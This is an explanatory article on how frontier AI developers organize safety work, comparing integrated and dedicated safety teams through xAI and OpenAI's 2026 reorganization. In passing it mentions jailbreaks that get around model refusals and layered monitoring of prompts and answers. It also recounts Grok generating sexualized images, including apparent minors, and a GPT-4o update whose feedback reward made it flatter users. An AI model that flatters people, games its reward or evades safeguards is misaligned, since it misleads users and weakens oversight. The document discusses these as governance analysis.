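# "Safety is everyone's job": integrated and dedicated safety teams at frontier AI developers

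## Safety work at an AI developer and four ways to organize it

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They employ safety staff, whose main job is to find, measure or reduce harm from the company's models. The developers disagree about where in the company these staff should work. Elon Musk has defended having no separate safety department at his company xAI, and OpenAI moved its safety teams into its research organization in 2026. Other people want a dedicated safety team with the power to delay a launch. Still others would put safety staff inside the research and product teams and have a separate group check their work. The choice affects who learns of a problem with a model and whether they can act on it.

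### What safety staff do

Safety work begins before training, when staff help choose the data and may remove material that would teach the model something dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 rules for handling severe risks, lists this filtering among its possible safeguards. The drawback is that a model trained without material on pathogens is also less useful to a biologist.

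In post-training, which follows initial training, the company shapes a model's behavior with examples and feedback. Safety staff use this stage to teach the model to refuse, for example, a request for help with a weapon, and to keep refusing when a user tries a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusal.

Staff also test for dangerous abilities. At OpenAI they start with automated tests and compare the scores with levels they set beforehand. If the results are unclear, the company can add slower work, such as attacks on the model by human experts or studies in a biology laboratory. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, to learn what it could do for someone who had got past the refusals. For biological weapons, the tests cover five steps, from the first idea to the release of the agent. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities,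 because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

If a model has a dangerous ability, someone has to build safeguards around it. Anthropic's public log of changes to its safety policy (2026) includes a plan from October 2024 with four layers: limits on who gets which level of access, filters that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a process for finding and patching new jailbreaks. The slower monitoring might use a cheap model to scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.

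Before launch, safety staff write up what they found and advise on whether the safeguards are good enough. Someone else usually decides whether the company releases the model and on what conditions.

After launch, safety work focuses on how people use the models. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that wrote and enforced usage policies, monitored use, and passed what they learned to teams working earlier in the process. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, response teams also look for the root cause of any safety incident.

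Some of these jobs require working more closely than others with the people who build the model. Filtering training data or changing post-training requires access to the training process and some cooperation from the people who run it. Testers can do their work with just a copy of the model, computing power and time, and developers already give some of this testing to outside organizations. So a way of organizing safety work that suits one stage may suit another badly.

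### Doing, checking and deciding

People who argue about safety teams often confuse three tasks: doing safety work, checking it, and using the results to decide whether to release the model. Safety work includes filtering data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and running tests. Checking means that someone else examines whether that work was good enough. The claim that safety is everyone's job is about who does the work. The usual reply, that nobody should evaluate their own work, is about who checks it, so both can be true of the same company.

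OpenAI's published rules keep these fairly separate. Staff test the model and write reports on its capabilities and safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from several parts of the company, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. The advisory group has limited power. Company leadership appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership may also decide without the group, so it can review a release but cannot block it, or "filibuster", in the framework's word.

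The board's role has changed too. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, called for the advisory group to send all reports to leadership and the board at the same time. Under the 2025 version, a board committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports, but to request one it must first know that there is something to ask about.

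Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has been in force since July 2026. Under it, in-house experts draft a report on the company's risks every three to six months, and colleagues critique it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose directors, are told promptly afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers already create.

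The checking step in this procedure has become vaguer. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of February 2026, Anthropic promised comments from "separate internal reviewers". In the July version, it promises only to ask for internal feedback. The same people may well read the drafts, but Anthropic no longer promises that the readers will be separate from the authors.

Some developers specified less than this in writing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Meta left the release decision to a "leadership team" without making clear who was on it. xAI provided for risk owners, who are responsible for reducing particular risks, but did not identify a body to oversee them. Both companies' frameworks dated from the summer of 2025.

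The most detailed division of labor, with four roles, is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Executives who run research or product are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, who must not run research or product, monitors how the company manages those risks and is responsible for risk assessments. Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the process works, and a board committee oversees all of this work. A company that fills all four roles counts as meeting the code's measure on dividing responsibility, but it may try to meet the measure another way. The code doesn't specify which teams most safety staff should belong to.

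Auditors have older terms for much the same idea. The teams that build a product are the first line. The second line is an internal group that checks those teams' controls but does not build the product. The third line is internal audit, which reports directly to the board, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues for a third line at AI companies but concedes that it adds friction and that senior management can capture it.

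### The four arrangements

The arrangements differ mostly in reporting lines and stop authority. A reporting line is the chain of managers who set a person's tasks, pay and promotion. Stop authority is the formal power to halt a training run or release until someone resolves a problem.

In the first arrangement, there is no separate safety department. People in each team handle safety as part of building the model, and they answer to the team's leader. In the second, the company merges safety into research, and the specialists may keep their own leader, who answers to the head of research. Both are forms of integrated safety work. The third arrangement is a dedicated safety team with its own head, budget and agenda. Its defenders want a strong version that also has stop authority. The fourth puts safety staff inside the research and product teams and adds a second line, a separate group that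 checks them. These staff may be embedded, meaning they work in the team every day while the separate group manages and promotes them.

| Arrangement | Who sets the staff's tasks | Who promotes them | Who sees the evidence first | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separate department | The team's leader | The team's leader | The team | The team's leader or the chief executive |
| Merged into research | The head of research, through a safety lead | Research managers | The safety lead, then the head of research | The head of research or the chief executive |
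| Dedicated team with its own authority | The head of safety | The head of safety | The head of safety | The head of safety, unless the chief executive or board overrules |
| Inside teams, with a separate check | The team's leader, day to day | The separate group if staff are embedded, otherwise the team's leader | The team and the separate group together | The separate group if it has stop authority, otherwise the chief executive |

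Real companies mix these types, and a table of formal powers leaves out what the sociologist Andrew Abbott called jurisdiction, a group's recognized right to handle a class of problems. In *The System of Professions* (1988), Abbott studied how groups such as doctors and lawyers win jurisdiction and lose it to rivals. For safety staff, it is the recognized right to judge whether a model is safe enough. A team with formal stop authority has little jurisdiction if everyone expects the chief executive to overrule it, while a respected researcher with no formal power may have a good deal because colleagues will not ship over that person's objection. Abbott also described weaker settlements in which one group only advises another, and the role of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is close to this.

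However a developer organizes its safety work, its chief executive can usually stop a release, and sometimes does. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer will withhold it at signs of trouble, either by choice or because the law requires it. Amodei had the authority to act on his own concern, but the way safety work is organized matters more when the concern comes from someone lower in the company.

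### A flaw found five days before launch

A hypothetical company is five days from launching a model when a tester discovers that a long conversation can get it to write working code for attacking water utilities' control systems. The method works about one time in three. A proper fix, with new training and another round of tests, would take two weeks. The company has already announced the launch date, and its sales staff have made promises to customers.

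Developers do get alarming results late. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that tests from the previous few days had changed its view of an upcoming model called Astra. The night before publication, it had concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. That finding reached the company's leadership quickly. Whether the hypothetical tester's finding would also reach leadership quickly depends on where the tester works.

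Suppose there is no separate department. The tester tells the team's leader, who knows the model well and can put people on a fix that afternoon. But the leader has also promised the launch date. If the leader decides that one success in three is tolerable and that monitoring will catch the attackers, the tester's only recourse is to complain openly to the chief executive about the person who writes the tester's next review. Most people would hesitate to do that, and if the tester keeps quiet, nobody outside the team learns of the flaw.

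At a company that has merged safety into research, the tester can report the finding to a specialist, the safety lead, who understands it at once and takes it to the head of research. The head of research can delay the launch and can also assign post-training staff to help, which might cut the two weeks to one. But the head of research is also responsible for shipping on time. If the two disagree, the safety lead takes on much of the risk the tester would otherwise face for insisting, and will need the head of research's goodwill the next time the team wants computing power.

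A dedicated team with stop authority makes the five days much easier. The head of safety hears about the flaw first and holds the launch, and the chief executive must then either wait or openly overrule the hold. The tester risks almost nothing by insisting and may even gain by it. This creates a different problem, because a team whose standing depends on finding flaws has a reason to call them serious. The greater danger is that the tester never finds the flaw. A team outside the training group may get the model late or test an older version. Colleagues who expect the team to block them have little reason to show it more than they must.

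When a separate group checks the work, the tester reports a flaw to the team's leader and the group on the same day. The team starts on the fix while the group judges whether it is good enough. If the group has stop authority, it can hold the launch itself. Otherwise it takes its objection to the chief executive or the board, who at least hear from someone other than the person who wants to launch. If the group decides an embedded tester's promotion, the tester risks awkwardness with teammates but not the promotion. If the team's leader decides it, the tester is nearly as exposed as with no separate department, though people outside the team now know about the flaw. All this assumes that the group understands the model well enough to judge, but a group that has only the team's own write-up may end up checking only the paperwork.

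Written protections would be of limited help to this tester. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously and choose among several recipients, and it protects them from retaliation. But the tester may have no breach to report if the leader followed every rule and they only disagree about whether the flaw is tolerable. Retaliation can also be hard to prove, because a manager who passes over a difficult colleague a year later usually leaves no proof of the reason.

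Much of this example rests on guesses about how people behave under pressure, and defenders of the four arrangements make different guesses. They part on three questions of fact:

1. Does working inside training and product teams give safety staff more influence? Defenders of integration say that it leads to adoption, the use of a safety method or finding in a model that the company actually ships, whereas a separate team writes reports that builders ignore. If they are wrong, the main argument for merging safety into research fails.
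2. Can integrated safety staff still object to a release when the person they must oppose controls their pay and promotion? If they can, a separate group may add little except delay.
3. Have independent safety functions reduced harm in other fields? Spaceflight, oil and banking have all tried them. If they failed there for reasons that would also hold at an AI company, then giving a safety team stop authority on paper will not do much to protect anyone.

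## Safety as everyone's job, with no separate department

The best-known defense of having no safety department is a short post by Elon Musk. In February 2026 his company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, lost several senior people within days. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), a report for The Verge, quoted two former employees anonymously. One said "Safety is a dead org at xAI" and explained that the company had let its safety team go, leaving little safety review beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. The other said that engineers pushed their work straight into the public product, and that for a long time no human reviewed it first. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz posted some of these quotes on X, and Musk replied.

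Musk wrote that at xAI "everyone's job is safety", as opposed to "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla makes the safest car and SpaceX the safest rocket, both without a safety team. Mowshowitz reprinted the reply in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* and pointed out that Musk had not addressed the charge that engineers pushed everything straight to the public.

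SpaceX had bought xAI a few days before this exchange. The company later became SpaceXAI. In October, Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* that Musk planned to rename it SpaceXSI.

### The case for leaving safety to the builders

The argument behind Musk's one line is old and comes mostly from factories. It starts from the fact that the people who build a product control most of its hazards. Grok's image editor is an example. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, Washington Post) reported that X, the social network where many people use Grok, caught child sexual abuse images mostly by matching them against a database of known illegal pictures. A picture that Grok had just altered would not be in the database, so moderators had little chance of catching it. The engineers who built the editor could have made it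 refuse to undress real people.

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War, similarly told managers in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) to stop depending on inspection and build quality into the product from the start. By the time an inspector rejects a part, the factory has already paid to make it, and the process that produced the fault is still running. An AI company that finds a flaw days before launch is in a similar position, and it will be tempted to cover the flaw with a filter and launch anyway.

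Deming made exceptions for work where mistakes are inevitable and intolerable, such as making complicated integrated circuits or doing a bank's calculations. Frontier models look like another exception. Nobody knows how to train one that never misbehaves, and some misbehavior, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, would be intolerable. Deming's argument therefore supports starting safety work early, but it doesn't justify giving up checks at the end.

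Toyota gives ordinary workers real responsibility for quality. Anyone on its assembly line who sees a problem can pull a cord, which lights a signal and brings a team leader over. If the two of them can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that workstation, the line stops. Toyota wants workers to use the cord often. In *Toyota Kata* (2009), Mike Rother describes a plant where the president called a meeting when the number of pulls dropped, because workers might have stopped reporting problems.

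The equivalent at an AI company would be a rule that any engineer can hold a release until a designated person has looked at the problem. This would give the people who know the model best more power than many dedicated safety teams have. A company that followed such a rule in practice would have a strong answer to its critics.

A separate safety department may also make everyone else careless. Deming observed that two inspectors checking the same item can do worse than one, because each relies on the other. An engineer who knows that a safety team will test the model next week has some reason to leave the awkward cases to that team. Any company that adds a second group to check the first runs the same risk.

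Musk has a point about fake departments. A team that can only advise may improve the company's reputation more than the safety of its models, and may lead outsiders to press the company less. But a chief executive can give a safety department power, so a lack of power is a weak reason for a chief executive not to have one.

Musk's way of running companies partly substitutes for a separate safety channel. On the podcast that Mowshowitz reviewed, Musk described technical reviews in which everyone who works for his direct reports has to speak without preparation. An engineer in such a meeting could mention a danger without first persuading a manager who has promised a launch date. Mowshowitz liked the practice but thought it would be very hard to keep the incentives right.

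Deming would probably have disliked the slogan "safety is everyone's job." His *Out of the Crisis* told managers to drop slogans and exhortations and drive out fear, on the grounds that the great majority of problems come from the system, which only management can change. By that standard, making safety everyone's job requires management to give everyone the time and authority to do it.

### Tesla and SpaceX

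Musk's argument is stronger than his two examples. According to Mowshowitz, SpaceX has a flight safety team and a mission assurance team. Mission assurance means making sure that a rocket and its cargo will do what the mission requires. SpaceX has also had a vice president for build and flight reliability. Hans Koenigsmann held that job until 2021, when William Gerstenmaier, a former head of human spaceflight at NASA, took over.

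Mowshowitz pointed out that Tesla has an Environmental, Health & Safety team. Such teams mostly protect factory workers, so this one is weak evidence about how Tesla handles car safety. But Tesla also runs a crash laboratory, where engineers study how well its cars protect the people inside. Both companies therefore employ people whose main job is safety, whatever they call them. Mowshowitz also denied that Tesla makes the safest car, but on thinner evidence: three chatbots picked Mazda and a fourth picked Volvo.

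Both companies also face outside regulators. Carmakers in the United States certify their own cars, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigates defects and can order a recall. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, after one of these investigations, to change Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. SpaceX needs a license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch, and NASA spent years reviewing the Dragon capsule before certifying it in 2020 to carry astronauts.

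In 2024 the FAA proposed fining SpaceX $633,000 over two launches, and Musk accused the agency of "lawfare" and threatened to sue, ProPublica reported. The FAA's head at the time, Michael Whitaker, told Congress that SpaceX should have a whistleblower program and a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards. SpaceX strongly denied Whitaker's wider safety allegations, according to Teslarati, an enthusiast site that sided with the company.

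Dragon's record still counts in Musk's favor. In March 2025 NASA used a Dragon to bring home two astronauts who had flown up on Boeing's Starliner. But SpaceX had full-time safety specialists and a very demanding customer as well as builders who care about safety, so the record doesn't show how Dragon would have done with only the builders.

Rockets also differ from chatbots in who bears the loss when they fail. If a rocket explodes, SpaceX loses the rocket and perhaps the customer, so its engineers and shareholders both want to prevent failures. A harmful chatbot can be good for business. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72 percent higher in the first 19 days of January 2026, during a scandal over Grok's sexualized images of real people, than in the same part of December, according to figures that Siddiqui and colleagues cited.

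SpaceX's record looks worse on the safety of its own workers. A 2023 Reuters investigation documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries at the company, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Reuters' *At SpaceX, worker injuries soar in Elon Musk's rush to Mars* describes an accident in which part of an engine failed during a test and struck a worker. Two employees said that people had discovered the flaw before the test and had not fixed it. SpaceX has defended its safety record and says it provides extensive training. If the employees are right, the people closest to the hazard knew about it, as the case for relying on builders assumes they will, and the test still went ahead.

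AI developers have had weaker outside checks than launch companies. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Google, Microsoft and xAI said in May 2026 that they would give the US government early access to their models for review. The FAA, by contrast, can refuse a launch license. Musk seems to want more than early access. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in July that he wanted leading AI companies to review one another's most advanced models before release, with the government as a last resort. There would be little need for such reviews if developers could be relied on to catch every problem themselves.

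### When everybody's job becomes nobody's

Armand Feigenbaum, an American engineer who popularized the term "total quality control" in the 1950s, agreed that quality was everybody's job but thought it could then become nobody's. He proposed a group of specialists who would work only on quality and support everyone else's work on it.

Kaoru Ishikawa, a leading figure in Japanese quality control, disagreed. In *What Is Total Quality Control?* (published in English in 1985), he contrasted Feigenbaum's reliance on specialists with the Japanese practice of involving every division and every employee. The success of Japanese factories by then gave his view weight. But companies such as Toyota also kept inspectors and quality departments. After its huge recalls over unintended acceleration in 2009 and 2010, Toyota appointed chief quality officers for its main regions. Its workers could already stop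 the assembly line, but doing so does little to address design faults.

Psychologists have tested something close to Feigenbaum's worry. In an experiment published in 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané put each student alone in a room to talk over an intercom with what seemed to be other students. The other voices were recordings, and one of the speakers seemed to have a seizure. Among students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended. The figure was 62 percent among those who thought one other person was listening, and 31 percent among those who thought four others were. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead.

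If five real bystanders each had a 31 percent chance of going for help, and none of them affected the others, the chance that at least one would go is 84 percent. That is almost exactly the figure for one person alone. A company that shared responsibility among five people in this way would therefore lose little protection compared with relying on one person, but the other four would add none.

The problem gets worse when people can see each other. In another experiment that year, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported it. When students sat in groups of three, someone reported it in 38 percent of groups, although there were only eight groups. If the students in these groups had acted independently at the same rate as those who sat alone, someone would have reported it in 98 percent of groups.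 Each student could see that the others looked calm, and many decided that the smoke was probably harmless.

Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined the results of several decades of experiments and found that the bystander effect was real but weaker in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and somebody was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present.

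A strange test result from a model, though, is usually more like the smoke than a street fight, because it might mean something terrible or just a bug in the test. Unlike these strangers, engineers also know each other and expect to meet again tomorrow, which should make them more likely to speak up. So a company can't use the experiments to predict how often its staff will stay silent, but it does have reason to worry most about ambiguous warnings that many people can see.

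### Ten engineers and one owner

Simple arithmetic with invented numbers helps show when shared responsibility works. Suppose ten people notice the same flaw, and each independently speaks up with probability p. The chance that all ten stay silent is (1 − p)^10, so the chance that somebody speaks is 1 − (1 − p)^10. Now add an owner, an eleventh person whose job is to raise such problems and who does so 80 percent of the time.

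| Chance that each of the ten speaks up | Chance that somebody speaks, with no owner | Chance that somebody speaks, with an owner |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 84% |
| 15% | 80% | 96% |
| 30% | 97% | 99% |

Ten people who each speak up about 15 percent of the time are together as likely to raise a problem as the owner alone. That rate isn't high, and if people easily exceed it, an owner adds little.

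Defenders of Musk's view could object that appointing an owner makes the other ten less likely to speak up. That might be true. If each of them would speak up 30 percent of the time without an owner but only 2 percent of the time with one, appointing the owner lowers the chance that somebody speaks from 97 percent to 84 percent. But if each would speak up only 2 percent of the time even without an owner, appointing one raises the chance from 18 percent to 84 percent. Whether an owner helps therefore depends heavily on how willing people are to speak up before a department exists.

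The formula also assumes that the ten decide independently, which colleagues rarely do. They have the same boss and the same launch date, and often own shares in the same company. Suppose that half of launches are relaxed and half are rushed, and that each person speaks up 58 percent of the time on relaxed launches and 2 percent of the time on rushed ones. The average is still 30 percent. Somebody almost certainly speaks up on a relaxed launch, but the chance that anyone does on a rushed one is 18 percent, so the overall chance is about 59 percent instead of 97 percent. Adding more engineers doesn't help much, because the same pressure silences them too. The rushed launches probably also have the most mistakes.

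People who worked at xAI described pressures of this kind. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reported that staff heard "what matters is velocity and acceleration" at the February meeting where Musk reorganized the company. One of the former employees who spoke to Field said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." The other said that many decisions about what to ship took place in a group chat that included Musk and the whole company. In principle, any engineer can use such a chat to warn the chief executive directly, but every engineer can also see that nobody else has objected, much like the students in the smoky room.

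Even a designated safety lead may speak up much less than 80 percent of the time if they need the chief executive's approval, which would shrink their advantage over ten engineers.

The sociologist Susan Silbey made a related criticism in *Taming Prometheus* (2009), a review of the literature on safety culture. It had become common to blame accidents on a poor safety culture and to prescribe a better one. Silbey found that this often meant blaming the attitudes and behavior of individual workers, frequently those with the least authority. This left out conflicts of interest and differences in power. "Safety is everyone's job" has the same weakness if the company does nothing more than say it. A junior engineer and Musk may share the duty, but only Musk can easily delay a launch. A company with a large safety department can talk this way too, so Silbey's criticism doesn't prove that a department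 would do better.

### What happened at xAI

Most of the trouble at xAI came before Musk's post, so it cannot simply be blamed on the post's philosophy. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, xAI had an AI safety team of two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a safety report (Nolan 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). A few senior people also handled product safety, AI safety and model behavior, and in early December three of them announced that they were leaving.

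That same month xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, so that anyone with an account could use them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Musk said that Grok refused illegal requests and that he was not aware of any naked images of minors. Authorities in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. On February 3 French authorities searched X's Paris offices in a related inquiry into illegal content (Branch, 2026, *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*).

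Siddiqui and colleagues reported that safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities, and that these staff had trouble working out which xAI team to contact. This is the best evidence from the episode for naming someone responsible for safety, because even one person with the recognized job of receiving such warnings would have solved the problem of whom to call.

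It is less clear that an owner would have solved the rest. The warnings did reach some managers. xAI had also decided to allow more sexual content, and some former employees said that it had relaxed its rules on training Grok with such material. A safety department that objected would have been opposing the company's strategy and Musk himself. Appealing to the board would not have helped much, at least under the arrangements in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a 2026 filing for its share offering, because Musk could elect most of the directors. SpaceX did list Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode as business risks in its filings for the offering, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. The law requires companies to disclose such risks to investors, so someone was clearly responsible for that task.

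Critics of Musk can say that xAI had hardly any safety staff and produced the kind of harm such staff exist to prevent, while his defenders can say that its tiny safety team made no visible difference. The setup that failed was a small safety team with little power, working alongside builders whose company wanted them to make Grok more popular. Nobody has described anything at xAI that resembles Toyota's cord, so this episode is a poor test of whether shared responsibility works when it is done well.

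A lawsuit gives a different account of the problem. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, alleges that the company fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to its leaders. According to the complaint, which Claims Journal described in June 2026, Musk expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected it. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the allegations. Nolan (2026) noted in *X-odus* that Ba had led both research and safety, so the xAI of 2025 looks more like a company that had merged the two than one that had left safety to everybody. If Kim's account is right, a single manager could block a concern that the chief executive would have wanted to hear. That is an argument for giving staff a second way to raise concerns with leaders, through either a safety department or meetings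 of the kind Musk described on the podcast.

The departures are weaker evidence. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by mid-February and only two remained in March, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*. More than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok have left since SpaceX bought the company, Wayt reported in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*. Some former staff complained about safety, but they also complained that xAI was only catching up with its rivals. The merger had also given employees with shares the money to start something new.

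After the image scandal, xAI began recruiting for its safety team, including for a job building systems to detect abuse, spam and threats to children. Within a few weeks, Musk rejected the idea of a safety department in his post. Hiring safety specialists is consistent with having no safety department if they work inside other teams, but then safety is no longer just everyone's job. SpaceX has since agreed with the White House to form an internal safety team by the end of 2026.

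The models may have improved since then. When SpaceX released Grok 4.7 in September 2026, it said the model had set records on two tests of blocking malicious requests, one for biology and one for hacking (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). Builders can do a good job of teaching a model to refuse such requests without a separate department, particularly when the company wants it done. The image editor was a harder case because the company wanted the feature.

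## Safety teams merged into research: OpenAI's 2026 reorganization

According to a Verge story reprinted by TechYes, OpenAI expected in August 2025 that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, would be one of five people reporting directly to the chief executive, Sam Altman. A year later the head of safety was three levels below Altman, inside the research organization. OpenAI still employed people whose main job was safety, unlike in the arrangement Musk defended, but it had changed who managed them.

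### How safety moved under research

The first change came in the spring of 2026, when Altman told staff that he had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to work on fundraising, supply chains and data centers, according to The Information's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model*. Safety went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the president, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a blog post about the same report. The blogger seems to have confused a chief research officer with a chief risk officer, so the post is not a very careful source, but its account fits what happened in July.

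Chen had some responsibility for both capability and safety before the reorganization. When he became chief research officer in March 2025, OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) described his job as pushing the frontier "in capability and safety".

In July 2026 Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, according to Zeff's *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Wired, 2026). Glaese, already a vice president of research and the head of alignment (the work of getting models to do what people intend), became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke told staff the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*.

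Other people with safety roles left that summer, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist. The significance of their departures is unclear. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* listed them among a wave of departures that also included the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, and one of its sources thought the company was clearing out weak leaders. OpenAI had previously dissolved three safety-related teams: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and, in February 2026, Mission Alignment, whose seven members moved to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

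### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and designed ways to contain the danger. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The technology site TNW repeated the story in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), then added OpenAI's denial at the top of the article.

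On August 18, an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and that all reported to Jain. The spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", no longer using the word "interim". TNW conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

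Both accounts say that senior people in different parts of the company are responsible for different kinds of risk, and TNW treated this as agreed. TNW also reported that Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, had moved after about five months to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems. The spokesperson's statement did not contradict that. The accounts disagree about whether the people doing this work still form a team. OpenAI says they do, under Jain, while the Financial Times reported that the team ended and its duties passed to existing groups.

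OpenAI has kept the Preparedness name before while dividing the work among several teams. In April 2025, after Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as head of Preparedness, a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that teams for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards were among those now sharing the work. Ten months later OpenAI hired Scandinaro to lead Preparedness. Outsiders can therefore infer little from the name's continued use about how closely these people work together.

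The more important question is whether anyone looks at all the risks together. TNW wrote that no single team now had the whole picture, and OpenAI's answer is in effect that Jain does. Some dangers involve more than one specialty. A model with middling knowledge of biology might be much more dangerous if it could also break into a laboratory's computers and copy the information it lacked. The biology and cybersecurity leads could each correctly conclude that the model was below the danger level in their own area. Somebody needs time to combine the two findings, and Jain also has to run the rest of safety.

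TNW overstated the loss in one respect when it wrote that, under the old structure, a named team owned the decision that a model had reached a critical threshold. Preparedness staff carried out assessments, but the chief executive had the final say.

Some staff were still uneasy. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes a source who told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball". This is a single anonymous remark, made while executives were leaving every few weeks.

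### Why OpenAI wanted the merger

In a memo to staff that Zeff saw, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much more often and taking less time to release them, and so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." Chen told Zeff in a statement that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in the main decisions about models, products and launches. Brockman defended the late-July restructuring by saying that more advanced technology needed "more robust" safeguards. CTech quoted him as saying that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

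The point about speed is a good one. If fixing a serious flaw takes two weeks, the fix uses about 8 percent of a six-month release cycle but a third of a six-week one. So the faster a company releases models, the more disruptive it is when safety staff find problems at the end, and the more its managers will want to overrule them. Safety staff may also have less time to look for problems. According to Obsolete, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, though a spokesperson suggested this description was unfair.

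A company could also solve this problem by releasing models less often. In the parts of the memo that Zeff quoted, Chen treated the pace of releases as fixed and asked how safety could keep up.

### Which decisions come early

The case for integration depends on how much a company has already decided before a model's final tests, starting with the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the data and trained models from scratch. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material with 300 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), and they did about as well as ordinary models on unrelated subjects. Filtering is only a partial defense, because the models could still use dangerous information that someone put in a prompt. But a company can't filter the data of a model it has already trained.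 It can start again, which for a frontier model may take months and be very expensive, or it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, though users may find ways around the refusals.

In much of post-training, the company scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to earn higher scores, called rewards. If the rewards favor the wrong behavior, the model learns it. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

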